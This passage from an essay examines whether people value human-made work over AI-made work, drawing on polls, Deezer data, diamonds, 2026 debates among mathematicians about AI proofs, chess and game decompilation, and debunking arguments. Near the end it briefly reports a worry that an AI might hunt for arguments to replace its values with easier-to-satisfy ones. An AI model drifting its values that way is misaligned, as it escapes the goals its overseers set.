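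About 12 percent of the occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports some of the scores on the researchers' repugnance scale of 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86. Family therapists, administrative judges and athletes scored between 5.5 and 5.7, while file clerks scored 2.17. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) also lists funeral directors and artists among the 12 percent.

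People may have different reasons for protecting these jobs. Athletes are the clearest case of provenance value, since people still want to see how fast a person can run even though cars have long been faster. People may find an automated judge repugnant mainly because nobody could hold it to account. And some parents may not believe that an AI could look after children better than people do, much as many Americans did not believe researchers who told them that two foods were identical.

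People were reluctant to automate the remaining 30 percent or so of occupations, including bakers and nuclear reactor operators, even with better AI, but they did not find the idea repugnant. Riley warns that such answers are easy to give while the question is hypothetical. The survey also didn't ask people about automating their own jobs.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs that they could do on a computer. For each task, they imagined an AI that could do it completely and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1 percent of all tasks, but for only 17.1 percent of tasks in arts, design and media. One worker in that group said, "I create my design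 by myself. For research, I use AI".

Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, and enjoyment predicted their reluctance slightly better than fear of losing the job did. Both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22). This is some evidence that people want to keep doing certain work for its own sake, although a person who enjoys a task may also be good at it and doubt that an AI would do it equally well.

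Shao and colleagues also report that workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary on 47.5 percent of tasks. I don't put much weight on this figure as a measure of what people want. Workers rated "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so a worker could answer 5 without wanting to be involved at all. The experts could also be wrong about what was necessary. They rated mathematics as one of only two occupations where AI could not function without continuous human involvement, about a year and a half before OpenAI announced its proof.

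### Pictures, songs and speeches

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, regularly surveys a panel that it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 adults to imagine liking something, or being helped by it, and then learning that AI was involved. Each question went to about half of them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the results, in percent:

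| What people learn about AI | React worse | No change | React better |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped write a candidate's speech | 71 | 25 | 3 |
| It will decide on their loan | 57 | 35 | 8 |
| It wrote a news article | 56 | 36 | 7 |
| It made a painting | 49 | 48 | 3 |
| It recommended a doctor's treatment | 45 | 41 | 13 |
| It was the customer service agent | 41 | 53 | 6 |
| It created a song | 38 | 58 | 3 |

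The speech probably comes first because voters expect it to reflect what the candidate thinks. With the loan and the news article, people may mainly worry about mistakes. The painting and the song are better tests of provenance value because the person has already seen or heard the work and liked it. About half would like the painting less and well over a third would like the song less, so the preference for human work is common but far from universal.

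The preference for human origin is also stronger among the young. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 66 percent of adults under 30 would like the painting less, compared with 36 percent of adults 65 and older. For the song, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if growing up with AI made people stop caring about human origin. But young people may be more worried about competing with AI for creative jobs, and they may care less once they are older.

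In the same survey, 76 percent said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether people or AI made pictures, videos and text. Only 12 percent were extremely or very confident that they could. Some respondents may want to know mainly to avoid being fooled by fake news footage, which is a good reason for labels but has little to do with art.

People expect AI to harm creativity in general, but many chatbot users think it helps their own. In June 2025, 53 percent of adults said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 percent said better. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 43 percent of chatbot users said chatbots helped their creativity and 22 percent said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and many of the pessimists may well be among them. Users may also consider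 themselves more creative when they end up with more ideas, even if the ideas came from the chatbot.

A May 2026 Elon University poll asked about purpose more directly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose and meaning, while 36 percent chose the opposite statement. However, the first statement began "By replacing human beings in most tasks" and the second "By freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Someone could easily believe both, since losing most tasks is much worse than losing the routine ones. Another result from the poll is easier to interpret: 39 percent of people who used AI language models felt at times that they were cheating.

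### Saying that one would pay more

Sultana, Islam and colleagues surveyed 70 people for *Struggle Premium*, published in April 2026, and 51 of them (72.9 percent) said they would be willing to pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. Most participants were students, the questionnaire was for readers of Bengali, and the researchers had deliberately recruited people familiar with digital creative content.

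The question is a bigger problem than the sample. Participants imagined choosing between a work that a person had visibly put effort into and a similar one that an AI had made "with no process", then answered yes or no when asked if they would pay more for the human one. The works differed in both effort and origin, so nobody can tell which difference participants would have paid for. The question also didn't name a price, so a yes could mean paying a cent more or twice as much.

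Participants who answered yes did not have to pay anything, and yes was also the more flattering answer, particularly just after several questions about whether AI art lacks emotional depth. About half of the participants had rarely or never bought creative work. In the IKEA experiments, by contrast, students who bid too much for a box could have to buy it. Sultana and colleagues call for studies of real transactions.

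### AI songs on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer detects and tags fully AI-generated music, so it can publish figures on what its users play. According to PCWPlus's *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian press report from July 2026, Deezer was receiving about 90,000 such tracks a day. On the busiest days in June, they made up more than half of all new uploads. But they accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

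Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. If the 2025 fraud rate still held, real listeners' plays of AI tracks would have made up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. A share that low would not by itself show that hardly anyone wants to hear AI music.

Deezer's own policies make that conclusion unreliable. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* notes that the company keeps AI music out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by October 2026. New musicians depend heavily on recommendations, so a human song left out of them would probably do badly too. The tag may also put off some listeners who would otherwise have enjoyed an AI song. Any AI song that Deezer fails to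 detect counts as human.

The comparison with uploads is also unfair to AI music, because uploads are all new while streams include the most popular songs of the last seventy years. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also get very few plays. A fairer test would recommend new AI songs and new songs by unknown human musicians equally often, and show the label to a random half of listeners.

Deezer also commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80 percent wanted labels on all AI music, including songs people made with some help from AI, and that 60 percent of streaming users wanted to keep fully AI-generated songs out of the main charts. Deezer markets itself as the service that labels AI music, so it stood to benefit from these answers, but they are consistent with Pew's.

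In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's internal data indicate that 57 percent have some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31 percent would be wrong about their playlists. These listeners evidently like how the songs sound, but their listening doesn't show whether they care who made them.

Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a setting that lets users exclude all AI music. The number of people who use it will be better evidence than stream counts, although it won't include some who care but never change their settings.

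### A sales call from a machine

In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a financial company in Asia telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan. The researchers varied at random whether the company's chatbot identified itself. The chatbot sold as much as experienced human salespeople when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80 percent when it said at the start that it was a chatbot.

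This is a much stronger reaction than Pew's survey would suggest, since 53 percent of its respondents said that learning they had dealt with a chatbot would not change how they felt. But Pew's respondents were imagining that the chatbot had already helped them, while the bank's customers could hang up before it had said anything useful. Chatbots were also much worse in 2019. So the customers may have hung up because they expected an unhelpful conversation, rather than because they objected to talking to a machine.

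A bookseller could run the same experiment with novels, but it would have to tell readers which books an AI had written. Otherwise, its sales figures couldn't show whether readers care. When Amazon began asking self-publishing authors in 2023 whether they had used AI to generate their text, it did not pass the answers on to readers.

### Natural and laboratory-grown diamonds

Diamond buyers know what they are getting. A laboratory-grown diamond is the same material as a mined one, and jewelers need special instruments to tell them apart. About ten years ago, laboratory-grown diamonds cost only somewhat less than mined ones. The mining company De Beers began selling laboratory-grown stones in 2018, at $800 a carat. In May 2025 it announced that it would close that business, and said that wholesale prices for laboratory-grown diamonds in jewelry had fallen by 90 percent. Mined diamonds have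 also become cheaper since 2022, but by much less, so the price gap has grown very wide.

The price gap widened because factories learned to make diamonds cheaply, which could have happened without any change in what buyers wanted, so it doesn't measure how much people care about natural origin. Meanwhile, many buyers switched to laboratory-grown stones. The wedding website The Knot reported that just over half of the engagement rings bought in 2024 had one at the center. Some of those buyers may have preferred a mined diamond but not at several times the price. Others may have chosen a laboratory-grown stone because they cared about origin and disapproved of mining.

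Buyers who still pay for a natural stone could have several motives:

- They may like the thought that it formed underground over a billion years or more.
- They may want something scarce, which a factory product is not.
- They may want other people to know that they spent a lot.
- They may hope to sell it again, and so care mainly about what the next buyer will want.

Only the first motive is clearly a provenance value. To isolate it, a seller would have to offer diamonds that the buyer could never resell or show to anyone, at prices that did not indicate which kind was rarer. Few people would want a diamond on those terms, which suggests that the other motives matter a lot.

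### A copy of a neon sign

The art market depends even more on the other motives. *Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023) gives an example from 2011, when the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show *Untitled* (2006), a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that spells out "America". The Tate Modern in London owned the piece and had set it up for British voltage. Ligon pointed out that the Brooklyn company that had made the original for him could make another. The Whitney displayed the new one under the old title and date, as a loan from the Tate, with the words "exhibition copy" in the wall text. The Tate took its own version down during the show, and the copy was presumably destroyed afterward.

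Adler, a law professor at New York University, contrasts the price of a neon sign with the $3,973,000 paid for one of Ligon's works at Sotheby's. She attributes the difference to a "norm of authenticity", which she calls "a mutually agreed upon fiction". A supposed Warhol can be worth millions of dollars or nothing, depending on whose definition of a real Warhol prevails.

The usual explanations of why originals matter don't fit the Ligon case well. Contagion can't explain the difference, since a company made both signs. Dutton's view that people value the artist's performance can't explain it either, because both signs came from the same idea and Ligon approved both. The Tate's version differs mainly in that the art world agrees to treat it as the work.

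Calling the norm a fiction goes a little too far. Money is also a convention, and people have good reasons to want it. The art market's convention probably grew out of a real interest in what artists did, since nobody has invented a similar one for shop signs. But Adler does show that the market's rules about which histories count are rather arbitrary. An AI that learned the value of objects from auction records would learn those rules and could badly underrate a grandmother's letters, which hardly anyone outside the family would buy.

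Adler also doubts that cheap copies destroy demand for originals, and thinks they often increase it. The Van Gogh Museum sells 3D copies of some of its paintings, each with an unbreakable seal so that nobody can pass it off as an original. If she is right, an AI that filled the world with perfect copies of Vermeers might push up the price of the real ones. But that would protect the value of works by famous artists, and do little for an unknown painter whose pictures now compete with free ones.

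### Where purchases match the answers

What people say matches what they pay for most closely with paintings. About half of Americans told Pew they would like a painting less if AI had made it, and collectors pay far more for an original than for a copy. The match is still loose, because Pew asked about enjoyment and collectors often buy paintings as investments.

What people say about origin differs most from what they pay for when the origin they prefer is expensive or when they lack the information to choose it. A couple who choose a laboratory-grown engagement diamond have seen both prices and decided that natural origin isn't worth the difference. Many listeners with AI songs in their playlists haven't made such a decision, because they don't know the songs are there.

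An AI that picks music for someone should therefore not treat a year of happy listening to unlabeled AI songs as permission to play more of them. It could tell her which songs are AI-made and offer human ones she would probably like about as much. If she keeps the AI songs anyway, her choice is some evidence of what she wants.

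## Reports from communities that AI has entered

Mathematicians can't avoid AI's effects on their work the way listeners can skip AI songs they dislike. Once an AI's proof is published, everyone else working on the theorem loses the chance to prove it first, even if they never use AI. Mathematicians argued about this publicly in the second half of 2026, and their statements describe the loss in much more detail than polls do.

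### Mathematics in 2026

In June a working group of mathematicians and scholars who study mathematics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They wanted to preserve proofs that anyone can check, named authors who answer for their results, and the understanding and judgment that mathematicians develop by directing their own research. They advised colleagues to consider whether preserving these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Most polls about AI leave out this kind of tradeoff, although signing the declaration doesn't delay anyone's results either.

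In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao asked colleagues to suppose that AI would soon do much of their research, and to work out what they wanted from research. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others, because whoever solved a hard problem often invented a technique that other people learned and taught. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of everything they cared about. An AI that solves hundreds of problems can raise this number while doing little for the other goals. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

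Tao divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and fitting it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the early stages most, so he expects "proof indigestion" in the later ones.

On September 11, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medalists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) wrote that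 this should have been one of mathematicians' most exciting weeks, but they were worrying about how the solution came about.

OpenAI's much larger release on October 6 contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. For 42 percent, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It soon withdrew three proofs. One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who thought one of the proofs would have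 earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

### What mathematicians say they lose

The medalists and Tao worry most about human understanding. Their worry is about what people end up knowing, not how they came to know it, so an AI could in principle remove it by explaining its proofs well, but AI has often failed to do this. The mathematics Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those OpenAI had solved. He tried to read the paper and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

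Tao wants more than better prose. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. He also wants authors to describe their false starts. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI provided summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Tao would go further and call a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even after a computer has verified it. But by this standard, someone could complete the AI's proof by learning to explain it, without having discovered anything.

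Credit depends much more directly on history. The medalists complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to cite the earlier work behind them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognizes a favorite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, which he calls "deeply creative". An AI's proof can evidently have a long human history, which readers will miss unless the AI cites its sources.

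The Leiden group also insists that credit should go only to humans. That is fair to the people whose ideas a model reuses, but it doesn't make anyone the discoverer of a proof that no person found. A mathematician who put her name on such a proof without disclosing the AI's part would misrepresent what she had achieved. If she disclosed it, as the group recommends, she could honestly sign as the person who takes responsibility for the proof's correctness.

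Mathematicians worry about how students will be trained, partly because students learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started by writing down the differences between consecutive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He discovered that taking repeated differences of other powers also leads to a constant. When a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it much better for having played with it himself.

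The boy didn't know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier, and working on a solved problem did him no harm. So students can train on problems that an AI has already solved, as long as they resist looking up the answer, which is difficult. In an interview in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University, calls AI an overly powerful temptation for students who need practice at getting stuck. Tao wants tight limits on AI in training for this reason. An AI tutor could help by giving hints first, although a student can always ask a different AI.

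The two declarations hardly mention the wish to find the answer oneself, and Tao wants mathematicians to care less about being first. Gowers comes closer to defending that wish. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including himself, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He declined to sign the medalists' declaration mainly because it seemed to treat the second attitude as wrong. For someone who wants to solve a problem themselves, an AI's solution is a loss however clearly the AI explains it. The medalists may have left out this loss because mentioning it would sound self-interested beside an appeal on behalf of students, so their silence doesn't show that few of them feel it.

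Some people want to keep doing mathematics by hand, whatever machines can do. The University of Edinburgh quotes a supporter of the Leiden Declaration who develops ideas without AI, just as they would not want AI to educate their children. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, points out that nobody decided mathematics was worth doing, any more than anyone decided that people should dance.

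No one knows how many mathematicians feel each of the four losses. More than 7,200 people had signed the medalists' declaration by September 16, but they were self-selected, and any of the losses could have led them to sign.

### The case for putting results first

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and could build on an AI's verified proofs in the same way. He compares famous open problems to finding longitude at sea, which took enormous effort before GPS receivers made it easy, and nobody misses the difficulty.

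The comparison favors his side, because sailors who didn't know their longitude could drown. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is enthusiastic about the October results but knows of no direct practical use for any of them. Waiting a few years for people to find these proofs would have done far less harm than withholding a cancer cure. But Aaronson does expect practical benefits eventually, if human mathematicians understand and apply the new ideas. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to do the understanding and applying too. This reason therefore weakens as AI improves, and without it the only reason left would be people's wish to understand for its own sake.

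Aaronson also defends the release against the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of astonishing formulas. Aaronson is right that a discovery can be welcome even if nobody asked for it. The objection is stronger when it comes from a particular person, such as a student who has asked not to see a proof.

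In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects AI to benefit economics enormously, even though fewer economists may carry the field's ideas in their heads. He finds this future disturbing and admits that his status is at stake. Because he is arguing against his own interest, his testimony is more persuasive than an AI laboratory's would be, though it is only a forecast.

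*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written by a mathematician, welcomes AI's help with stubborn theorems but denies that proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have not rewarded it accordingly, since they have long hired and promoted people for producing papers.

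### Chess and Go

Chess players faced superior machines much earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. People kept playing, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, which shows that a game can thrive long after people stop being the best at it. The figure doesn't show that computers helped chess, because many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many players.

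In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said he had stopped enjoying the game. Lee had learned Go as an art, and he felt AI had taken away much of the awe people once had for a player's originality.

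Lee's account describes what one great player lost, but he had also quarreled with the Korean professional players' association and, in his thirties, might have retired soon anyway. Many other professionals stayed and studied the machines' moves. The number of amateurs doesn't establish how AI affected Go either. Surveys in Japan counted more than ten million players in the early 1980s and fewer than three million by 2015, so most of that decline came before AlphaGo.

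### Rebuilding video games

Decompiling a game means reconstructing its source code from the finished program. Hobbyists do this to run old games on new machines, modify them, preserve them or find glitches, and some do it just for the challenge. A moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev tracked their progress, and its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced in October 2026 that the site was closing.

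*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Encounter wrote that watching a project's percentage rise was fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". With AI, it had become "a hollow numbers game". Encounter also wrote that people were copying unfinished projects, having AI complete them, and rushing out barely working versions, while contributing little to the original team's work. Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were made mainly by humans.

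Encounter's administrator called AI very useful when people use it properly, but found improper use extremely hard to define and police (焦生肉, 2026, *AI利用による悪用を防ぎきれない…ゲームの“合法”リバースエンジニアリングコミュニティが段階的に活動終了*). Encounter therefore closed partly because of how some people behaved. By November, some other decompilation communities had given up too (McClure, 2026, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*).

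The number of decompilation projects on Reddit rose sharply while the people who had built the hobby were leaving. Anyone who judged the hobby by its output would have thought it was flourishing.

### Why chess players kept playing

Chess differs from decompilation in several ways that might explain why one community survived and the other broke up.

| Practice | Can participants keep machines out? | Do people want a human performance? | Do outsiders want the result? |
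|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Mostly, through rules and checks | Yes | No |
| Decompiling games | No, anyone can copy public code | Rarely | Yes, to play or modify the game |
| Research mathematics | In contests, but not in research | Rarely | Sometimes, but seldom urgently |

Rules protect chess because players agree that a win with a computer's help doesn't count, and organizers can search people for phones. Online cheating is common enough to show that the rule needs enforcing. A mathematics department could forbid its students to use AI, but it can't stop a company from publishing a proof of a student's thesis problem.

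Audiences pay for professional chess, but that doesn't explain why millions of amateurs play with nobody watching. Most of these amateurs want a human opponent. Outside demand seems to have done more damage to game decompilation. Many gamers wanted a working version of a game and didn't care who had made it, which gave opportunists a reason to overtake the volunteers.

Another difference, which may matter most to mathematicians, is that a theorem can be proved or a video game decompiled for the first time only once. Two chess players can start a new game whenever they like, whatever machines have already played. A student can still prove a known theorem for herself, as Gowers did with his differences, but she can't contribute it to mathematics as a new result.

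Chess has all the advantages and decompilation has none, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive. Crosswords are a useful further comparison because most people who solve them have no audience, opponent or referee. People still solve them even though a computer program beat the human contestants at the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2021, perhaps because nobody else needs the answers and there is a new puzzle every day.

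## Which of these preferences deserve weight

People who solve crosswords by hand ask nothing of anyone else, so nobody has to decide whether their preference is justified. A mathematician who wants an AI company to leave her problem alone is asking for restraint that may leave other people worse off. An AI would have some reason to refuse if her preference turned out to be a mistake. Psychologists have given several unflattering explanations of why people care where things come from.

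### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief or preference by pointing to its cause. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the standard form for beliefs. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. If a woman chooses a belief by flipping a coin, the belief might still be true, but she has no reason to think so.

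Applied to provenance values, the argument runs as follows:

1. People prefer things with a certain origin because of magical thinking, a shortcut for judging quality, a wish for status, or habit.
2. None of these causes tracks whether origin really matters.
3. So the preference gives an AI no reason to honor it.

The causal premise is very hard to establish. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. A debunker has to show that people hold a preference because of the suspect cause and not for any good reason. Most of the experiments on labels and contagion show only that a suspect cause has some effect.

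### Magical thinking, shortcuts, status and habit

Belief in contagion seems the easiest to dismiss, since no essence of John F. Kennedy survives in his sweater. In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) studied this belief at an exhibition in Leeds of six tapestries by the British artist Grayson Perry. They asked 286 visitors to rate the tapestries and to say how far they agreed with statements such as "Each tapestry contains the true essence of Grayson Perry." Visitors who agreed more strongly rated the tapestries' artistic quality higher. The same was true of 199 Americans who saw the tapestries online.

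About half of the participants read beforehand that computer-operated looms in Belgium had woven each tapestry in about five hours. Reading this did not reliably change how strongly they believed in the essence, so the studies show only that the belief and the ratings are correlated. People may have found it easier to see something of Perry in tapestries they already admired.

The visitors who had just read about the looms still leaned towards agreeing, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Perry hadn't woven the tapestries, so they may have meant only that the designs expressed his ideas, which is not a magical belief.

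Liao and colleagues say that their results don't settle whether valuing authenticity is rational, but they cite the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who thinks it is. A review of her book *Things* in *The Philosophers' Magazine* describes one of her comparisons. If Zeus came to a woman looking exactly like her husband, he would not become the right person for her to love. Korsmeyer concludes that attachment to one particular thing is ordinary, and that the skeptics hold the implausible view.

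The comparison does show that such an attachment need not be superstitious. But a husband can love his wife back, which gives her a reason to love him that she can't have for loving an heirloom. Being common doesn't justify an attitude either. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, argued that wide agreement is no evidence for an attitude if evolution would have given us that attitude whether or not it was justified.

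An AI could tell the buyer of Kennedy's sweater that nothing of him remains in the sweater. She may lose interest if she mistakenly believed it held a trace of him, but she has made no mistake if she wanted a sweater that he had worn.

The preference is easier to debunk when it rests on a shortcut, such as treating "handmade" or "natural" as a sign of quality. That rule has often worked, but it fails once an AI's version is just as good, and that part of the preference should then disappear. Rozin's experiments suggest that the shortcut may not fully explain the preference.

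The wish to impress one's neighbors with a mined diamond deserves little weight because status is relative. If an AI helped everyone on the street to impress the others, nobody would end up ahead. This is a better reason than false belief, which status seeking need not involve. A man who buys the diamond may be right that it will impress his neighbors.

Habit is poor evidence that a preference is mistaken, because people also come to love their friends and home towns partly by spending time with them. But status quo bias gives an AI a reason to check whether people dislike a change only because it is new. If a family dislikes the AI's help for this reason, the dislike will probably pass, and the AI can wait.

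Some debunking arguments appeal to evolution rather than to habit or upbringing. According to Kahane, the philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that people value accomplishment apart from the pleasure it brings only because early societies that valued it did better. If so, the graduate student's reason for refusing the AI's proof looks weaker. But evolution explains at least as easily why people care about pleasure and pain, so an AI that dismissed achievement on these grounds and then set out to maximize pleasure would be applying the argument selectively.

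Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's remark that many undergraduates are unconvinced by Nozick's experience machine, and that few of these go on to graduate school in philosophy. The consensus among philosophers that the example refutes hedonism is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### Poor causes and good reasons

A preference can have a poor cause and a good justification. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonizing skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is true, anyone who rejects those views still has to answer the reasons Marx gave for them. Similarly, a collector who started buying original paintings out of snobbery may later buy them because she has come to care about what the painters achieved.

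This reply has a limit, because people eventually run out of reasons and have to rely on intuitions. Kahane warns that a principle can't defend an intuition if people accept the principle only because of that intuition. Elliot relies on people's reactions to the replica sculpture and the fake Vermeer. If belief in contagion produced those reactions, his argument can't show that they are sound.

Contagion is less likely to explain why people value an untouched forest, since no admired person has left an essence there, though Rozin suspects that people think contact with anything unnatural leaves a trace. It is even less likely to explain the student's wish. If an AI sends her a proof, she didn't find it herself, and anyone can see that without believing in essences.

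### Realist and anti-realist verdicts

Realists about value hold that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them, while anti-realists hold that value depends on people's attitudes. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments work only if realism is true, because otherwise there are no independent facts about value that our evolved beliefs could get wrong. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee only because his mother drank tea. This cause has nothing to do with the merits of tea, but he isn't making a mistake. Similarly, if people value human-made things for their own sake, they may not be making a mistake either, whatever caused the preference.

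Dale and Saad (2024) warn in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that anti-realism gives only partial protection against debunking. On one anti-realist view, the moral facts are whatever a person's attitudes would settle on after reflection with full information. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would abandon this belief on learning how it evolved, she is mistaken by her own standards. Similarly, a collector has a reason to discount her taste if she would be ashamed to learn that snobbery drives it, but not if she wouldn't care.

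For a realist, a successful debunking argument makes it less likely that human origin is valuable in itself, but that doesn't mean an AI may ignore people who care about it. An atheist who arranges a friend's funeral should still follow the religious rites the friend asked for, because the choice was the friend's. Debunking therefore matters more to whether an AI should preserve a preference in the next generation than to how it should treat people who have that preference now.

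Dale and Saad think a highly capable AI should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a mistaken change could make a safe AI dangerous, while even a correct one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. For example, an AI that learned to reject favoritism towards our own species might go on to dismiss the importance of friends and family. They also worry that an AI might seek out debunking arguments to replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy.

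### The charge of prejudice

A man who returned a bowl on learning that a Black potter had made it would be racist, even if he sincerely valued white potters' bowls for their own sake. His preference might also survive full information and long reflection. So people who return a bowl because an AI made it need to explain how their preference differs from his.

Many provenance values don't favor any group. A family that wants the grandmother's own letters doesn't want letters by any other human, and a student who wants to find a proof herself doesn't want it from her supervisor. People who want a wild valley don't want humans to shape it either. The charge of group favoritism is much more serious against a preference for work simply because a human made it.

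*The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2008) defends giving special consideration to human beings because they are human. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams replies that when racists have to justify themselves, they usually make false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. But "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself, as when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building and send help without asking anything else about them.

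Singer thinks killing a person is more serious because of properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should matter when being human does not. If they matter because we care about them, then being human matters too, because we also care about that. If they are supposed to be simply better, he thinks this assumes a "cosmic point of view" that doesn't exist. On his view, human beings can be more important to us without being more important to the universe.

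Grau (2016) defends this argument against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu objects that being human is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and that racists could treat race as a basic reason too. He imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and thinks we would hardly mind. Grau answers that people use an everyday concept of humanity, not a biologist's, and that this concept would include our silicon neighbors.

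Grau's answer is plausible, but it makes human origin less exclusive. If silicon neighbors would count as human because they had always lived among us, an AI that shared enough of our life might count too. Savulescu is also right that treating a category as a basic reason doesn't make it a good reason, as the man with the bowl shows. Williams himself accepts that the human prejudice may still be a prejudice even though it differs from racism.

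Preferring human-made work differs from racism because racism wrongs people. A potter whose bowl is returned because of her race loses a sale and is treated with contempt, whereas an AI with no interests loses nothing when someone returns its bowl. Preferring a human potter to such an AI is more like a taste than like discrimination. People can still judge the AI's bowl unfairly, as participants in the label experiments may have done when they rated the same picture as less creative when it was attributed to an AI, but someone can want human work and still admit that the AI's is just as good.

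### If AI systems have moral standing

If an AI has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, then refusing its work or denying it credit could wrong it. Williams thought that the only question about other animals was how we should treat them, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves. An AI can already produce words that ask for a justification, and if it also had interests, people would owe it an answer.

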